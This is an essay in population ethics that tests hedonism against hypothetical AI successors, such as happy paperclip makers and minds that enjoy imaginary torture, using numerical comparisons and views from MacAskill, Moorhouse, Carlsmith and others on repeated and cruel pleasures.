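We can also express these differences as gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse do this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, a research group that studies how the long-term future might go. They call the best future more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. If extinction has a value of zero, a hedonist who counts the paperclip makers' pleasure in full must say that a 31 per cent chance of their future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed human future, because 0.31 × 1,000 = 310. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one can think a gamble better and still think it wrong to take it, for instance because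 it imposes a large risk on other people. A hedonist can use the same distinction to call a torturer's pleasure good and his act wrong.

A low weight favors the human future only if there aren't too many paperclip makers. At a weight of 0.1, their future is worth only 100, far less than the human future. But artificial minds could be very numerous, and with ten times as many paperclip makers, their future would be worth 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. For any weight above zero, a large enough number of paperclip makers would make their future better than the human one. Anyone who thinks the human future is better however many paperclip makers there are has to either give these minds' pleasure no weight or limit how much trivial pleasures can add in total, as van der Deijl does for Porky and the oyster.

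Adding more cruel successors has the opposite effect if *k* is above 1, and makes the future worse. At *k* = 1.5, ten times as many of them make their future ten times as bad, −5,000 instead of −500. At *k* = 0.5, they make it ten times as good, at least before we count the victims. When there are many such successors, a small disagreement about how bad it is to enjoy suffering therefore leads to a huge disagreement about the future's value.

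### A waste of galaxies

A hedonist can't object to paperclip-making for leading to harm, since we have stipulated that it doesn't. The only remaining objection is that it displaces other pleasure, but the amount could be very large. Suppose the successors use 1 per cent of their resources to run their own minds and turn the other 99 per cent into paperclips, which feel nothing. If 1 per cent supports 1,000 units of pleasure, all of their resources might have supported 100,000, so the paperclips have displaced 99,000 units. A hedonist can call that a terrible waste and still value the successors' pleasure just as highly.

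This may explain some of our reaction to an example in Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy*. He imagines a sect of humans who are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but who mainly want to spend their money on paperclips, which they keep in neatly sorted boxes in their gardens and garages. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. He then supposes that the sect prospers by entirely fair means until most of the resources of the future go towards paperclips, but everyone else still has ample room to pursue other things. He thinks this would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", though a very different kind of disaster from one in which the sect killed everyone and took their things.

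Carlsmith much prefers joy, understanding, beauty and love to paperclips. But he doesn't say how much the members of the sect enjoy their hobby, so a hedonist could agree with his verdict because most of the matter in his future isn't part of any conscious being. To test hedonism, we have to imagine that the successors only dream of making paperclips, so that all their resources go into happy minds. Someone who still calls this future a waste must think it matters what those minds take pleasure in.

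MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar case, a future full of "happiness machines" that are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves, this future loses almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of striving, art and friendship might be wasteful, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines. They don't say which view is right. They think rival theories of well-being mostly support the same choices today, since money, health and education help people on any of them, but will support different choices once a civilization can design minds however it likes.

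Some utilitarians are more sympathetic to minds with odd goals. They point out that people already get real satisfaction from things that look arbitrary, such as owning a luxury watch, and that wanting a watch doesn't seem much nobler than wanting a paperclip. That is a good reason to think the AI's satisfaction has *some* value. But the watch's owner presumably has friends and other interests too, and Law's distinction between a life and a single pleasure suggests that something can improve a life without being enough to fill one. These utilitarians also doubt that real unaligned AIs would be as strange as the paperclip maximizer, because developers train AIs largely on human writing, and the AIs may pick up human ideas of what is valuable from it.

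The wireheading post gives a different reason to discount the successors' pleasure, which is that their minds are unlike ours. It holds that the experiences of animals and other beings are valuable in so far as they resemble human experience. A commenter replies that a species without humour could then dismiss human laughter as worthless, and that one which had never felt anything like torture could dismiss human agony. The author accepts the first result and says that the aliens would merely have different values. The second is harder to accept. Resemblance to human experience also seems to be the wrong standard here, because a human sadist's pleasure fully meets it.

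People who sympathize with the successors may also confuse two judgments. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* takes up a distinction from a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, between an AI that is a moral patient, whose interests matter, and an AI whose preferences it would be good to satisfy. A happy paperclip maker could be a moral patient, and so wrong to hurt, even if its plans for the galaxy were terrible. An AI that felt nothing might fill the galaxy with happy, friendly, curious people. A hedonist should much prefer the second AI to be in charge if it produces more pleasure.

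An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes a compromise for people who worry that AIs pursuing the good might create something alien to human values. We could govern the region of space around us by current values and use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. This would protect the human future in the example, and would sacrifice little if space is plentiful. But somebody would still have to decide what to produce in the distant regions, and a hedonist and Moore would give the AIs very different instructions.

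MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the value of a future might be the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. In one of their illustrations the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02 because one score is so low. If the worth of what people enjoy were one of the factors, and paperclips scored 0.03 on it, then a paperclip future could score well on every other factor and still be nearly worthless. This is much like giving the pleasure a low weight, and we would still have to justify the number.

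*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product can never be negative, although people could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wild animals across the universe. The model also cannot represent Moore's universe of cruel minds unless at least one factor can go below zero. But two negative factors multiply to give a positive result. If cruelty and a second evil each scored −0.5, a future with both would score +0.25 before the other factors were included, and so would be better than a future with only one of them.

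### Cruel successors

Carlsmith doesn't extend his tolerance to sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers. He distinguishes minds that like something "merely meaningless" from minds that like something "actively evil", which is roughly the difference between trivial and cruel pleasures. When the victims are real, a hedonist can usually agree with him. If successors get 1,000 units of pleasure from torturing victims who suffer 1,500, the total is −500, and the effects reply applies as it does to a human torturer.

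The argument that a victim's pain outweighs a sadist's pleasure works less well if many minds enjoy the same torture, since the combined pleasure of a large enough crowd can outweigh one victim's pain. Critics of utilitarianism have to invent large crowds of human sadists, but a civilization of artificial minds might have billions of members who could all watch one recording, so a hedonist can no longer dismiss such numbers as too fanciful to matter.

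Now suppose that the victims are imaginary. The successors, like many copies of Smart's deluded sadist, spend their time delighting in torments that nobody feels. They harm no one, and we can suppose that their design ensures they never will. The effects reply then fails because their pleasure has no bad effects, so a hedonist must call their 1,000 units of pleasure better than the human future's 300.

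Smart would say that our horror at this civilization is a poor guide, because we learned it from human sadists, who do harm. His explanation is most plausible here, since we have no experience of minds that are cruel but completely harmless. He and Moore would agree about what to do with actual sadists, but not with this civilization. If it already existed and we could end it painlessly and leave nothing in its place, Moore would have a reason to do so and Smart would have a reason not to.

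Hedonists and their opponents would rarely disagree about what to build. An engineer who can make minds enjoy imaginary torture can presumably make them enjoy imaginary sunsets as much. A hedonist should think the second design at least as good. It is also much safer, because a mind that enjoys the thought of suffering might one day find a way to cause it. The dispute would affect the choice only if cruel pleasures took fewer resources to produce than innocent ones or were more intense.

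It may also be hard to ensure that the victims are imaginary. No one suffers when a human merely pictures someone in agony, but a powerful artificial mind might picture its victims in such detail that they could think and feel. Carlsmith expects that people will become able to create suffering in digital minds on personal computers, and he thinks nobody should be free to do this, even in private. If a vivid enough fantasy can contain a real victim, then some sadists who seem deluded are right that their victims are real, and the victims' pain counts against them in the ordinary way.

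Minds that share their makers' goals could have disturbing pleasures too. Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* tells a story about humans devoted to ants. They meet an anteater, which they regard as "evil incarnate", kill it with spears, and go home with "a deep sense of satisfaction". From the ants' point of view, these humans are perfectly aligned. To a reader, they have enjoyed killing an animal for eating its normal food. Whether their pleasure is cruel depends on what they enjoyed. If the anteater's escape would have disappointed them, they were enjoying its death. But if they would have been just as happy to see it wander off for good, they were enjoying the ants' safety, and Hurka could call the pleasure good.

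### The thousandth paperclip

Making paperclips is repetitive, and Bramble thinks that a purely repeated pleasure adds nothing to how well a life goes. Suppose the 1,000 units of pleasure belong to a single immortal mind, which gets 1 unit from each of 1,000 paperclips. The first ten feel different from each other, and every later one feels like one of those ten. On Bramble's view, the mind gains only 10 units. Human beings repeat their pleasures too, but the paperclip future would be better only if they lost more than 290 of their 300 units to repetition.

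The result changes if we divide the same work among 1,000 minds, each of which makes one paperclip, enjoys it and shuts down. Each mind has the pleasure only once, so each gains 1 unit, and the total is 1,000 again. It would be strange if the paperclip future were a hundred times better because the successors had short lives.

One way to avoid this is to say that a pleasure adds no value to the world if another mind has already had one exactly like it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if diversity matters morally, a future made up almost entirely of identical lives could lose nearly all its value, even if each life is as good as possible for the one who lives it. But the same claim is hard to accept about pain. The commenter on the wireheading post takes it as obvious that a thousand identical experiences of being burned alive are worse than one, and few people would disagree.

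If identical pains add up but identical pleasures don't, a civilization of cruel successors has a very low value. Suppose 1,000 identical sadists each get 1 unit of pleasure from hurting a different victim, and the victims, also identical, each suffer 1 unit. A hedonist who counts every experience gets 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Someone who counts the pleasure once and the pain every time gets 1 − 1,000 = −999. That is closer to what most people would say about such a civilization, but the same rule implies that 999 of every 1,000 identical innocent joys add nothing to the world's value, even if each is the first joy its owner has felt.
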